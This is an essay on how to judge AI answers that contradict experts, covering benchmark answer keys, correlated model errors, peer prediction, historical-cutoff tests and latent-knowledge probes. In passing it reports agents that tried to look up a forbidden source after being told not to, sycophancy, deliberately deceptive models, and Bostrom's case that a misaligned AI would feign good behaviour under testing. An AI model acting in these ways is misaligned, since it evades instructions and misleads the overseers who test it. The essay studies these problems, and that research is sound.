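A person who can't judge a mechanic's reasoning can still see whether the car starts. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* calls a subject a *cognitive island* if it offers outsiders no such test and has no connection to another subject that does. Particle physics isn't an island, because although most people can't assess a particle physicist's work, nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor produces power. Nguyen thinks that morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands, and that philosophy may be another.

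An AI's success at proving theorems doesn't test its moral advice, because it doesn't use its moral conclusions in the proofs. The proofs could all be correct even if the moral conclusions were all wrong. Engineering, by contrast, tests physics because engineers use the physics, so serious errors in it would eventually cause reactors to fail.

Nguyen worries mainly that people on a cognitive island will choose advisers who share their mistakes. Someone with reasonably good moral judgement may choose a good adviser, but a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose a bad one, who will make his views worse. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber* and argues that even honest and careful people can get trapped in one. AI could make these echo chambers more common, because a sycophantic chatbot can adapt to a person's mistakes within one conversation, whereas finding a human adviser who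 shares them all takes some searching.

Nguyen thinks advice on an island can still be useful, because people can sometimes recognise a better judge than themselves. An adviser might keep raising arguments they hadn't considered but accept on reflection, or a friend might point out details in a painting that change how they see it. An AI can do both, and a user who has had this experience many times has some reason to take its next surprising answer seriously. But she still judges the arguments herself, so if her judgement is poor, bad arguments may impress her as much as good ones.

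A person who is right to trust the AI may still have no way to convince anyone else. The philosopher Sarah McGrath observes that we have no moral equivalent of an eye exam, a test everyone accepts that would show whose moral judgment is good. Nguyen argues that showing others that an adviser is good is a different problem from finding a good adviser for oneself, and a harder one. An arbiter has to solve the harder problem, because people who already disagree about the answer must all accept the arbiter.

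### How answer keys hide correct dissent

An AI loses points when it answers correctly but the answer key is wrong. As AI improves, a growing share of its apparent errors may be cases where it is right and the experts are wrong.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a test built from more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews, which are careful summaries of the evidence on medical questions. An AI system searches for studies and writes a conclusion. A language model then divides the conclusion into single claims, and another labels each claim as supported by the Cochrane review, contradicted by it, or neither. The test counts a claim as correct only if the review supports it, so a true claim that contradicts the review lowers the AI's score.

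Scoring AIs by how often they agree with the reviews can rank a less accurate AI first. Suppose the reviews make 100 claims, of which 95 are true. One AI repeats all 100 and gets a perfect score. Another corrects four of the five false claims but gets one of the true ones wrong. It is right about 98 claims, three more than the first AI, but ranks second because it matches the reviews on only 95.

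In its main test, SciConBench avoids one version of this problem by filtering out search results published after the review, so a system can't lose points for finding newer studies. The filter also stops systems from looking up the review itself. Jung found that some tried to do this even after being told not to.

Jung and colleagues also examined three tools that the public or doctors already use, without this filter. At least one claim contradicted the Cochrane review in 50.8% of OpenEvidence's conclusions, 56.3% of Google AI Overview's and 59.0% of Google AI Mode's. Most of these contradictions are probably the tools' mistakes, because Cochrane's authors examine the evidence much more thoroughly. But some could reflect newer evidence or an error in the review, and the percentages don't distinguish between these explanations.

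Deciding whether a claim contradicts a review is also hard. Two experts gave the same label to only 69% of the claims they both examined. The AI judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, so it was a reasonable substitute for a second expert. But because the experts disagreed so often, one label is weak evidence that an AI has made a mistake.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) had experts and an AI judge assess claims from chatbots' answers about politics and current events. More senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in force.

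The 60% includes the ambiguous cases, so it doesn't mean that the AI was right in most of these disagreements. The experts' instructions made such cases likely, because experts were told to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and otherwise to mark it true, even if it was ambiguous. An AI that correctly noticed a problem with an ambiguous claim would therefore count as mistaken.

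Still, the review considerably improved the AI judge's record. Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of its "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. The experts had originally agreed with only about 62% of its "false" verdicts, if the 85% includes all the verdicts they agreed with and 60% of those they disputed.

Rechecking only the cases where the AI and the experts disagree misses false claims that both accepted, so a fairer review would also include a random sample of the cases where they agree. That would improve an answer key for factual claims, but it wouldn't provide an impartial judge for a contested question, because the reviewers would have opinions of their own.

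### Deferring on moral and philosophical questions

Most people see nothing odd about taking a mechanic's word that a car needs a new belt, but taking someone's word that euthanasia is wrong seems different. Nguyen describes two common explanations: people ought to make up their own minds about morality, or they can't tell who the moral experts are.

The first explanation is partly about understanding. Someone who stops eating meat because an AI told her to may not be able to explain why eating meat is wrong or work out whether the same reasons apply to eggs. If she believes it only because the AI said so, she may also change her mind as soon as a different AI disagrees. These are real losses, but they don't show that the AI is wrong. If the AI is right that farming causes terrible suffering, animals are better off when she stops eating meat, whether or not she understands why. She can also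 act on the AI's answer now and try to understand the reasons later.

Michael Cholbi builds on the second explanation to argue that moral advice is useless, because only someone with moral expertise can recognise a moral expert, and such a person doesn't need the advice. Nguyen replies that most people are neither experts nor complete novices. A teacher who has to decide immediately whether to report a student for plagiarism might rely on a colleague who usually reaches the same conclusions but faster. Someone who knows he often misjudges what is racially offensive might rely on a friend who doesn't, because he has found the friend's judgement good on other moral questions.

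The reply works well for ordinary advice, and it could justify relying on an AI in similar situations. It is harder to apply when the AI contradicts nearly everyone. The man with the blind spot can ask several people who don't share it, and their agreement helps confirm that the problem is his. If an entire society has a blind spot, nobody in it can provide that confirmation. Past societies accepted slavery, so such blind spots are possible, and an AI that noticed one would be very valuable. But an AI with a moral defect would also contradict nearly everyone, and the two AIs could look alike for a long time.

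Philosophy in general raises a similar problem about who counts as an expert. Goldman distinguishes the main questions of a subject, such as whether people have free will, from questions about the arguments and who has defended them. An AI can know the arguments better than any professor, and users can check its account of them against published work. It would then be an expert in what Goldman calls the weak sense. An expert in the strong sense must also have many true beliefs about the main questions, and philosophers can't agree on who has them.

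The case for deferring also depends on whether moral questions have correct answers. Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that the question about meat has a correct answer, and a 70% chance that the AI is right if it does. She should then give the AI's answer a 42% chance of being true and the opposite answer 18%. The remaining 40% is the chance that neither is true in the sense she had in mind, and it supports the majority no more than the AI.

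If there are no moral facts, an AI may still help someone work out what their own values imply, and it might show that their view depends on a false belief, for example about whether fish feel pain. If moral truth is instead whatever a society accepts, a large enough consensus would be right by definition, and an AI that contradicted it would be mistaken about that society. Few people who argue for moral reform could accept this, since it would mean that the first opponents of slavery were wrong until they had persuaded enough people.

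### Letting a superintelligence work out ethics

Some philosophers hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out the right moral views for itself. Petersen (2016) argues for this in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starting with a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. That goal leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips too small to hold paper. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal really is.

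To learn a goal, a machine needs some standard for telling a better version from a worse one. If the standard is another goal, then that was its real goal already. Petersen suggests that the machine could use coherence instead, and adjust its goals and beliefs until they fit together. A coherent machine would plan for its future selves to continue its projects. Since software can copy and rewrite itself, the machine would find no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, or between its own goals and those of its designers. It would then try to reconcile its goals with everyone's, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

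The last step is the weakest. A machine could understand how its goals came from its designers and still not care what they want, just as people can understand why evolution gave them a taste for sugar without trying to serve evolution's "purposes". Petersen also mentions Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to cause as much suffering as possible. Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical.

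Even if that estimate is right, people would still have to work out which kind of machine they had built. An ethical superintelligence might give them excellent arguments that something nearly everyone does is terribly wrong. A coherent Caligula might give excellent arguments for the same conclusion about something harmless, if banning it would cause enough misery.

Coherent extrapolated volition, the idea of following what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, ties the answer more closely to human beings. But somebody has to decide whose wishes to include, whether animals or future people count, and what to do if the wishes still conflict. These are moral questions. If the designers answer them, the result depends on their moral views, and if they leave them to the AI, they are already deferring to it.

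### Who could act as arbiter

An expert panel is the most obvious candidate for an impartial judge. For NewsBench, Wilde and colleagues recruited journalists, policy specialists and intelligence professionals with a range of viewpoints, so that the standards wouldn't reflect the preferences of one faction. This range makes a panel more widely acceptable, but someone has to decide which viewpoints to include. Even a balanced panel isn't neutral between the AI and the experts if the AI contradicts every panelist.

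A panel's agreement can be misleading too. Wilde and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The experts scored 0.72 when judging whether an answer was politically neutral, but only 0.39 when judging whether a claim was true. This is probably because they had a detailed flowchart for judging neutrality but differed over how strictly to apply the factual standard, rather than because neutrality is easier to determine than truth. For example, they could reasonably disagree about how many countries must criticise the UN Security Council before it is true that "most states" do. A high score therefore shows that people can apply the same rules consistently, but reasonable people could still dispute the rules, as Wilde and colleagues acknowledge.

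Another approach is to look for agreement between people who normally disagree. On the social network X, users write notes that correct misleading posts, and X generally displays a note only if people who have tended to disagree in the past rate it helpful. This approach assumes that both sides share some standards of evidence, and that a true correction will eventually appeal to both. That is often reasonable for a false quotation or a misleading photograph, but it fails when an AI contradicts a belief that both sides hold. If conservatives and progressives both think that eating meat is fine, they will reject a note to the contrary, however good its argument is.

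Courts have to settle disputes even when experts disagree, so they need rules about whom to hear. According to Goldman, the main American test from 1923 to 1993 admitted scientific testimony only if its method was generally accepted in the relevant field. An expert could use an accepted method to reach an unpopular conclusion, but the test would exclude a correct conclusion from an AI whose method specialists didn't yet accept. In 1993 the Supreme Court made general acceptance one of several factors, along with peer review, but both still depend on the opinions of other experts.

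A court can also end a dispute without finding the truth. Jurors, as Goldman notes, can't investigate the witnesses' track records, but people obey the ruling because the law requires them to. This makes courts useful when somebody must decide who pays for a damaged building. A ruling that the Badminton House *Lute Player* is genuine might determine whether a buyer gets a refund, but it would give historians no reason to change their minds.

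A second AI could check the first one's sources and catch mistakes like the one about Iran's missile programme. But using it as the final judge assumes it is reliable on the disputed question, which is what people wanted to know about the first. The two may also make the same mistakes. NewsBench's factual judge runs on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. When it scored four chatbots, it found no false claims in 91.1% of the answers from ChatGPT, which was running on GPT-5.5. The next best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 75.4%. ChatGPT may really have been more accurate, but a judge built on the same model would also tend to miss that model's mistakes. Repeating the test with judges from other companies would help separate these explanations.

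## Testing an AI on questions that have no answer key

Nobody can mark an AI's answers about rent control or eating meat as right or wrong without an impartial judge. But people can still compare those answers with each other, with other judges' answers, or with the AI's results on questions that have known answers. These comparisons catch different mistakes, and most of them work badly when the judges make the same mistakes.

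### What disagreement proves

Suppose two judges answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 20. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 20, so together they have made at least 20 mistakes, and at least one judge has made ten or more. We can work this out without knowing any of the answers, but we can't tell which judge is worse, and both could also be wrong on many of the other 80.

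*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into a general method for multiple-choice judgements. The user enters how often each judge gave each answer, and the method works out every combination of scores the judges could have got under any possible answer key. An alarm goes off if no key would let all of them meet a standard the user has set.

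Very crude counts can be enough to show that graders made mistakes. GPT-4 and the creators of a benchmark each graded 25 pairs of chatbot answers, and could prefer either answer or call a tie. GPT-4 preferred the second answer 18 times, and the benchmark's creators preferred it ten times. Even without seeing the grades for each pair, we know that they disagreed on at least eight pairs, so at least one side graded four or more pairs wrongly.

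*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), a companion paper, applies the method to AI models that grade other models, to reduce the need for an endless chain of graders checking graders.

Leading models disagree often enough for these limits to matter. Lenz Research, part of a fact-checking platform, cites a comparison in which models with similar accuracy differed on 16% to 38% of the questions in two reasoning tests. If two models differ on 38%, at least one of them must be wrong on 19% or more. Jordanova (2026) had five frontier models rate claims from the platform's users on a five-point scale from true to false, and they disagreed on 63% of 997 claims. If only one rating of each claim can be correct, at least one model was wrong on 126 claims or more. Neighbouring ratings may both be defensible, though, so some of these disagreements may not involve a mistake.

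When judges agree on everything, the method can't rule out any score, because they could all be right or all be wrong. It also can't show whether a question has a correct answer at all. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that experts who write an answer key should report the highest accuracy their disagreements allow. In the benchmark above, human experts agreed about 80% of the time. If two experts disagree on 20% of the pairs, at least one of them is wrong on at least 10% of the pairs, so a key based on their opinions is a poor way to distinguish a 95% accurate AI from a 97% accurate one.

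### Estimating accuracy from patterns of agreement

Statistical methods can also estimate each judge's accuracy, but only by making assumptions about the mistakes judges make. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene developed such a method for records in which several doctors had assessed the same patients but nobody had recorded the correct assessment. It first treats the most common answer for each patient as correct and scores the doctors against it. It then gives more weight to the doctors who scored well, works out the likely answers again, and repeats the process until the results stop changing.

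The simplest version needs three judges and yes-or-no questions. If the first two are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and have independent errors, they agree with probability *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Doubling this and subtracting one gives (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1), which we can call *s*₁₂. The other two pairs give *s*₁₃ and *s*₂₃, and the three can be combined:

(2*p*₁ − 1)² = *s*₁₂ × *s*₁₃ / *s*₂₃

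Suppose we have three judges, two AIs and an expert consensus, and any two of them agree on 68% of questions. Each *s* is then 0.36, so 2*p* − 1 is either 0.6 or −0.6, which means that either every judge is right 80% of the time or every judge is right 20% of the time. The agreement rates fit both equally well. Users normally assume that the judges do better than chance, which is reasonable for most subjects but less so when the dispute is about whether a whole profession has made a systematic error.

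S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed in 1980 that two judges can be enough if they assess two groups with different proportions of true cases. Their method was for medical tests, but it could also be used when an AI and a panel of historians judge whether paintings are genuine, with one batch from museums and another from attics. Each batch provides three independent figures: the shares accepted by both judges, by only the AI and by only the historians. The six figures are just enough to work out six unknowns: the share of genuine paintings in each batch, and how often each judge is right about genuine paintings and about fakes. This works only if each judge is equally accurate on both batches, which is doubtful if the attic paintings are in worse condition.

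In their basic form, both methods also assume independent errors. The table shows how the three-judge estimate changes if each judge's true accuracy is 80% but the two AIs share some of their mistakes. The experts' errors remain independent of the AIs' errors.

| | True accuracy | Estimate if the AIs' errors are independent | Estimate if they correlate at 0.56 | Estimate if they are identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
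| Each AI | 80% | 80% | 92% | 100% |
| Experts | 80% | 80% | 71% | 68% |

A user who trusted the last column would side with the AIs in every dispute, even though the experts would be right in half of them. Conversely, if two panels of experts had learned from the same textbooks, an AI as good as the experts could look much worse than them.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimate language models' accuracy from how much the models agree with one another, and use the estimates to weight their votes. Their methods consistently beat a simple majority vote on two standard datasets and one about maternal health. They prove their main results under the independence assumption, but extend them to cases where it fails. Better voting across a whole dataset doesn't show that the weights are right on the questions where most of the models are wrong.

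### Checking whether answers fit together

A user can check an AI's consistency without a second source by asking it several logically related questions and looking for answers that can't all be right. Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance that rents in a city will rise next year and, in a separate conversation, a 55% chance that they won't. The two should add up to 100%, so to make them consistent the AI has to change at least one of them by 7.5 points or more.

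We can improve these forecasts without knowing what rents will do. Subtracting 7.5 points from each gives 52.5% and 47.5%. If rents rise, the squared errors add up to 0.463 for the original pair and 0.451 for the corrected pair. If rents don't rise, the totals are 0.563 and 0.551. The corrected pair has the smaller total error either way, so the inconsistency proves that the AI could have given a better forecast.

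Other checks use the same idea. The chance that rents rise and construction falls can't exceed the chance that rents rise. A record can't be more likely to be broken by 2030 than by 2035. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed using such checks to find mistakes in systems that are better than any human. They found that GPT-4's forecasts broke rules like these, and that a leading chess program sometimes evaluated equivalent positions very differently. Paleka and other colleagues later found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to make more accurate ones.

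That correlation is a reason to prefer a consistent forecaster, but it can't show that any particular answer is true. Suppose a model learned history from an encyclopedia in which every date was ten years too late. All its dates would be wrong, but it would still put events in the correct order, give the right ages for kings when they died, and pass any check that compared one date with another.

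In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025), models wrote true and false statements about films and books, and later had to say which were which without seeing the original labels. A model that can't recognise its own false statements fails the test. But the paper points out that a model can be consistent about a subject and still be wrong about it.

### When all the AIs agree

If several AIs from different companies all reject the experts' view, their agreement is weaker evidence the more often they make the same mistakes.

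*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company had made each model.

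Some of this overlap comes from the questions, since a good multiple-choice question has a wrong answer that would tempt people too. But the overlap limits the value of a vote among models whatever its cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

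Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two responses was better. Each matched the answer key 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Suppose a consensus is right 90% of the time and two AIs are each right 92% of the time, with errors independent of the consensus's errors. If one AI contradicts the consensus, it has a 56% chance of being right. If both AIs give the same dissenting answer, the chance rises to 94% if their errors are independent of each other, but only to 67% if their errors correlate at 0.56.

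More models add less and less. Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for how many independent judges would provide as much information as *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten older open-weight judges (models anyone can download) had a correlation of about 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. At a correlation of 0.56, three judges are worth 1.4 independent ones, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The formula describes how precisely we can estimate the judges' average error rate, so it doesn't directly give the chance that a majority is right.

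Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the 0.56 correlation. Suppose 4% of the key's answers are wrong, and two models are each right 96% of the time, with independent errors. Each would score about 92% against this key, and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.46, because both are marked wrong whenever they are right and the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key hardly changed the correlation, but they tested this on the weaker judges, which were wrong so often that a few bad labels made little difference.

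Forecasts avoid this problem because the outcome eventually shows who was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier research that typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But good forecasters' errors can also be correlated, because if two of them correctly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't occur, both are off by 70 points. The comparison with humans would be more convincing if the human forecasters had answered the same questions as the models.

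Models even share habits that have nothing to do with knowledge. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gave open-weight models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Although there was no right answer, some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also tried five ways of combining up to 125 answers to each real question, including weighting them by stated confidence, but none did consistently better than asking once.

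Agreement between models is more informative when there are many ways to be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models was a good way to select correct answers on reasoning problems, where independent mistakes tend to scatter across different answers. If three models separately calculate that the answer is 4,817, they are unlikely to have all reached it by accident. The paper also found that voting can't reduce the error rate below a certain minimum, because the models share some blind spots.

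The question of whether rent control makes housing cheaper in the long run has only a few possible answers, so models that get it wrong will often give the same wrong answer. They were also trained on the work of many of the same economists and campaigners. A second opinion is therefore more useful if it comes from a system that makes different errors, even if that system is less accurate overall. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the correlation between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so adding variety doesn't always improve accuracy.

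### Answers that are more popular than people expect

A majority can be wrong even when the group contains people who know the answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find those people's answer without knowing who they are. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

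Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. *The First Derivative of the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019) reports that in one survey of MIT students, 33% answered no, while the average prediction was 23%. The correct answer, "no," was therefore the surprisingly popular one.

To see why this can work, suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would if it were. People know these percentages but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, and they start out thinking both possibilities are equally likely. Someone who leans towards yes then thinks there is a 60% chance that it is the capital, because 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, so she predicts that 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78% will say yes. Someone who leans towards no thinks the chance is only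 20% and predicts 66%. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% say yes, while the average prediction is about 73%. "Yes" still has a majority, but it gets fewer votes than people expected.

Across 490 questions, including dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. Prelec and colleagues prove that the method finds the best answer given the evidence that ideal respondents have, but that answer can still be false if the evidence is misleading.

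The method could help judge an AI that disagrees with an expert consensus. If an AI claimed that rent control lowers rents in the long run, an anonymous survey could ask economists whether they agree and what percentage of their colleagues would agree. If 20% agreed and the average prediction was 8%, that would support the AI, because more economists share its view than their colleagues expected. But people can also underestimate how many others hold a false belief. If 5% of a population believe a false conspiracy theory and everyone expects only 2% to, the theory is surprisingly popular. The method works only when people's predictions reflect how many would believe the claim if it were true and how many would if it were false.

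This method has done less well when the voters are language models. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested it and several related methods with four models on 871 questions about computer code. All the methods were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, though their confidence was better calibrated. Liu attributes the lower accuracy to the models' shared training data. Ai and colleagues also conclude that the method is no better than majority voting for language models. They propose a modified version, the "inverse surprisingly popular" method, which beat majority voting in their experiments.

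Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested their own inverse rule, which picks the answer that is less popular than predicted. It was right 80% of the time on a set of very hard yes-or-no questions but no better than chance on others. But the models were right on only 5.7% of those hard questions, so reversing their answers would have worked even better.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

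*Peer prediction* scores each source by how much its answer helps predict the other sources' answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), a language model called the expert estimates how likely model B is to give a certain answer, then estimates again after seeing model A's answer. If the expert's probability for B's actual answer rises from 30% to 60%, A scores log(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69. If it falls to 15% instead, A scores about −0.69.

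The expert only has to predict answers, not judge whether they are true, so it can be much weaker than the models it helps to assess. Qiu and colleagues found that ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing when they assessed deceptive models five to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. They also used scores from a tiny model to retrain a model about 60 times larger that had been deliberately made deceptive, and recovered most of its lost truthfulness.

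The underlying theorem shows that no model can expect to gain by misreporting its answer while the others report honestly, provided that all the models start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for large, varied groups whose initial beliefs differ.

An honest model can still be mistaken. If every model honestly gives the same false answer, each model's answer predicts the others' well, and peer prediction can't detect the error. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed model can still do well, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. That may be true if the model explains its answer, but a lone dissenter that answers only "no" gives the expert much less information.

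### Tests on the past

Researchers can also train a model only on text written before a certain date and ask it about beliefs that experts held at the time and later abandoned. For example, they could ask a model trained only on text from before 1914 about continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912. Unlike the other methods, this one can directly measure how accurate the model is when it disagrees with experts, because we now know who was right.

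The test must also include old beliefs that scientists still hold. Suppose a model rejects 10 of 20 beliefs that scientists later abandoned and 30 of 180 that they still hold. It is right in only a quarter of the cases where it contradicts the experts, but a test limited to abandoned beliefs would show only its 10 correct dissents.

In late 2025, researchers in Zurich and Cologne announced Ranke-4B, a family of models trained from scratch on dated historical text, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Songrun He and colleagues have built models with a separate version for each recent year, mainly to study financial markets without hindsight. When they used these models to predict share prices from news, the results suggested that hindsight had given ordinary models only a modest advantage. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the much harder test of whether a model trained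 only on text from before general relativity could come up with the theory itself.

Historical models are small partly because there is much less old text to train them on. If one accepts a mistaken theory from 1913, that is weak evidence about whether a much larger model could find today's mistakes. Rejecting the theory would be stronger evidence, as long as the model hadn't seen the answer.

Leaks of later knowledge are hard to prevent. A scanned book from 1905 may have a foreword from 1980, and a library catalogue may give the wrong date. Researchers who use a modern AI to write practice conversations for a model trained on old text can accidentally pass on modern knowledge. The questions can also hint at the answer, because someone who asks about moving continents has picked that idea out of hundreds of forgotten ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found some forecasts so close to 0% or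 100% that the models had probably read about the outcome, and repeated its analysis on a clean set of 414 of the 568 questions.

Even a few leaks can ruin the result. Suppose a model would have rejected two of 20 mistaken beliefs on its own, but leaked text gives it the modern answer to six others. It will appear to have spotted eight, and it will look most insightful on the six that leaked.

### Carrying over a record from questions that can be checked

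An AI's record on other questions may provide some evidence about the one in dispute. Much of the safety research and strategy that people might hand over to AIs is hard to check. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt suggests first testing the AIs in similar fields where people can judge the results better. For example, researchers could withhold what physicists have learned about string theory and see how much of it an AI works out by itself. One way he mentions to do this is to use models with very early training cutoffs. Another is to use organisations' unpublished research, which an AI is unlikely to have read.

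A good record in these tests could still be misleading if the AI has learned to give answers that people approve of. To test for this, Greenblatt proposes varying the quality of the human feedback. Suppose researchers know the answers to 100 questions but train a model using less knowledgeable graders, who mark 20 of them wrongly. A model that has learned to find the truth should contradict the graders on most of those 20, while one that has learned to imitate their judgement will repeat their mistakes. The researchers can then train another copy with graders who mark only ten wrongly, and see whether the model's mistakes also fall from about 20 to about ten.

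If the model's accuracy depends heavily on its human graders, nobody should expect it to correct mistakes that the best of them make. If its accuracy hardly depends on them, the model is more likely to be right where even the best graders are wrong. Greenblatt hopes for something like a graph that researchers could extend to harder questions and better feedback, but he doubts the results will be so tidy. Even with a tidy graph, researchers would have to extend it beyond the last point where anyone knows the answers.

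*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about using an AI's performance on questions with known answers to judge its reliability on questions without them. The paper builds on Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. A person who is excellent at one kind of reasoning is often good at related kinds, but an AI's abilities may not go together in the same way. An excellent score on one type of task therefore doesn't justify assuming that the AI has broad abilities beyond it. The paper adds that a silly mistake on an easy task doesn't show that an AI lacks ability elsewhere. Critics overlook this when they dismiss an AI's moral views because it once miscounted the letters in a word.

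An AI's track record on checkable questions can be useful evidence about its answer to an uncheckable one if both require most of the same steps. To judge the effects of rent control, an AI has to predict how landlords and builders will behave, notice flaws in statistical studies and work out which cities are comparable. Researchers can test each of these skills separately. If the AI is better than economists at all of them, that is a good reason to take its overall answer seriously, even though nobody has tested how well it combines them. It is harder to name checkable skills that would help someone judge correctly whether eating meat is wrong.

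*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how an AI's mistakes could differ between questions whose answers people can check and contested ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice, so those that remain tend to be the ones they miss. Some may also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an AI designing a test for deception might give the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. People will eventually find such errors where they can check the results, but on a contested question the errors may just look like surprising conclusions.

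### Saying what is true or what people would believe

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows *eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. People watch through a camera, but a thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's predictions might account for the theft even though the people watching see nothing wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore wanted to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

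People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would both answer those cases correctly. The *direct translator* reports what the AI's internal model of the world implies, while the *human simulator* reports what a person who saw the camera footage would believe. If the thief has taken the diamond but the footage still shows it in place, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

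If an AI contradicts what nearly everyone would conclude from the available evidence, it probably isn't just simulating an ordinary person's conclusion. It could still be simulating the conclusion of the user who asked, as a sycophantic system would. Simulation is harder to rule out when the AI agrees with a consensus, because an AI that simulates human conclusions would agree even if its internal model contained strong evidence that the consensus was wrong.

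Some researchers have tried to avoid the incentives that shape an AI's answers by reading its internal states directly. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a pattern in language models' internal activity that behaved like a truth value, giving a statement and its negation probabilities that added up to one. The method needed no answer key, and on average it was slightly more accurate than asking the models directly. But a pattern that tracked what most people believe would also pass this consistency test. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method could pick up other prominent features instead, such as the opinion of a character mentioned in the text.

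Alex Mallen and colleagues had more success with a method that uses some known answers. They trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They also trained a *probe*, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, on questions without Bob. When Bob appeared and the model answered wrongly, the probe could usually still recover the right answer. Measured by how well true statements were separated from false ones, the probe closed 89% of the gap between questions with and without Bob, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to train it.

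This shows that a model can contain a correct answer it doesn't state, and that a probe can sometimes find it. But the researchers had created the mistake themselves and knew the correct answers. When nearly everyone shares a belief, a probe for truth and a probe for human opinion would give the same readings on every training question. They would differ only where people are wrong, and nobody can tell which probe is which without already knowing some of those cases. Researchers could reduce this problem by using questions that most people get wrong but specialists have settled, though a probe that matches the specialists' answers might still be detecting specialist opinion.

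### Whether good behaviour in a test is evidence

All the tests described so far are much less useful if an AI knows it is being tested and wants to pass. Bostrom has argued that an AI with bad aims could behave well while it is weak, because people would shut it down or change it if it misbehaved. We should then expect good behaviour from both a trustworthy AI and a dangerous one.

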